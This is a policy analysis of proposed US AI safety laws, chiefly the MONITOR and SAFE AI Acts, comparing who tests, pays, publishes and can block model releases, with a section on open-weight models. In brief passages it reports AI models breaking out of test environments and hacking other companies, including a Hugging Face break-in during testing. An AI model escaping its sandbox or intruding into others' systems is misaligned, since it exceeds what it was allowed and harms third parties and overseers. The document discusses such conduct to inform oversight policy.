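In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not fail again (Schiff, 2026). He called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and said a law was needed to make all companies accept them. Such a law would address the weakness in Anthropic's voluntary promise, since a developer that refuses to admit evaluators may be the one that most needs them.

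Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organizations for testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already deals with new models.

When nobody is sure a model is safe, an emergency power lets the developer sell it unless the government has enough evidence to stop the sale, while a license makes the developer wait for approval. Aircraft makers already need approval before they can sell a plane, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed that approval is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. A license based on a weak private audit could even do harm, because customers would take it as the government's assurance that the model was safe.

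### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes closest to full government testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the bill on November 19. The full discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

Jacobs's main reason was that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She added that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The outline also includes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,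 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and the models would have to meet the government's safety standards. Internal use matters because a model can do harm even if its developer never means to release it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. However, that break-in happened during a test, so a rule about deployment might not have applied.

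Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability addresses external harm more directly than an audit does, because the victims of a break-in could demand compensation even if they were never customers. It would work well for damage that a developer can afford to pay for, but the evaluators and the power to block would matter more for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

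According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. The US center could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers would make the center very different from the organization whose first director insisted that it was not a regulator.

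Some of these limits would be much easier to enforce than others. Officials can count the chips a developer uses, but Khan says there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She warns that whoever designs the measurement will largely decide what counts as dangerous. If the companies supply both the method and the data, a strict law could end up enforcing their preferences.

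Staffing would be another difficulty. If the center spent its entire budget on experts, it could hire roughly 40 with the $10 million the Associated Press reported, or 60 with the $15 million Sexton cites. Dividing them evenly among five developers would give each 8 to 12 experts and leave nobody to build cyber ranges or run biological trials. Sexton wants the center to have at least $100 million a year, whether it does the testing itself or licenses others to do it.

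Hashim and colleagues consider time the bill's biggest problem. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. AI models went from failing the UK institute's expert hacking puzzles to solving most of them in only about a year. A slow start is partly unavoidable, because evaluators without tests or secure computers would achieve little. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for staff and facilities before the new duties begin.

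None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers would prefer a single set of national rules, but Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, there could be a period with neither in place. State laws would provide some protection during the 18 months SAFE needs to become operational.

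The bills are unlikely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The five approaches compared

The government itself now tests models under only one of the five, Executive Order 14409, the June order behind the voluntary 30-day reviews. The entries for FRONTIER combine the July bill's rules on payment and reporting with the revised bill's general approach. Dashes mark points that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills leaves open.

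| Approach | Who tests | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own team and an outside auditor it hires | The company | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board; the company can publish if it wishes | Only the company |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government agencies, if the developer volunteers | The government, with no new money | The government, but the tests are classified | Nobody under the order; the government has used export controls separately |
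| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer | Developers publish model information; auditors report imminent catastrophic risks to the Commerce Department | The Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | — | — | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government, as the evaluators' employer | — | The Commerce secretary |

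Debate about the bills has focused on the power to block a release. The right to publish deserves as much attention, because most models will never be dangerous enough to block. A bank choosing between two legal models would learn a lot from a public report on how easily each can be hijacked, but nothing from an unused emergency power. The US center's comparison with DeepSeek showed the value of such reports before officials stopped them.

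### The objection about open models

David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, has warned that voluntary testing could become a legal requirement and shut out open models. The first part of this warning is reasonable, since the accord itself mentions turning its steps into law and Schiff wants to make voluntary monitors compulsory. Someone who thinks the eventual law would be harmful therefore has a reason to oppose even a harmless voluntary test.

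Developers of open models would have trouble complying with some of these laws, because they can't monitor a model or switch it off once people have downloaded the weights. A law that required developers to be able to do both would in practice ban publishing a powerful model's weights, even if it never mentioned open models. Small developers could also struggle to pay for audits. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the leading companies.

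The effect depends mostly on how Congress sets the threshold. If a law covers only the most capable models at any given time, it will miss most open models, because even the best ones are some months behind closed ones. If it covers any model above a fixed level of hacking ability, open models will reach that level a few months after closed ones do. A fixed level makes more sense for safety, since a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. But defenders can use those few months to prepare, so Congress could raise the level for dangers they have learned to handle.

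Khan's worry is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. She points out that rules on reporting incidents would in effect exempt open models, because their developers can't see what happens after release. An emergency order to suspend such a model would also come too late. Testing before release is more valuable for a powerful open model than for a closed one, because nobody can correct a mistake afterward.

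American law also has limited reach over the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models. A strict licensing system could stop an American company from publishing a model while a Chinese rival released a similar one that anyone could download. That would hurt American developers for a smaller gain in safety. Government testers could still examine the Chinese model as soon as it appeared and warn hospitals and power companies about what it can do.
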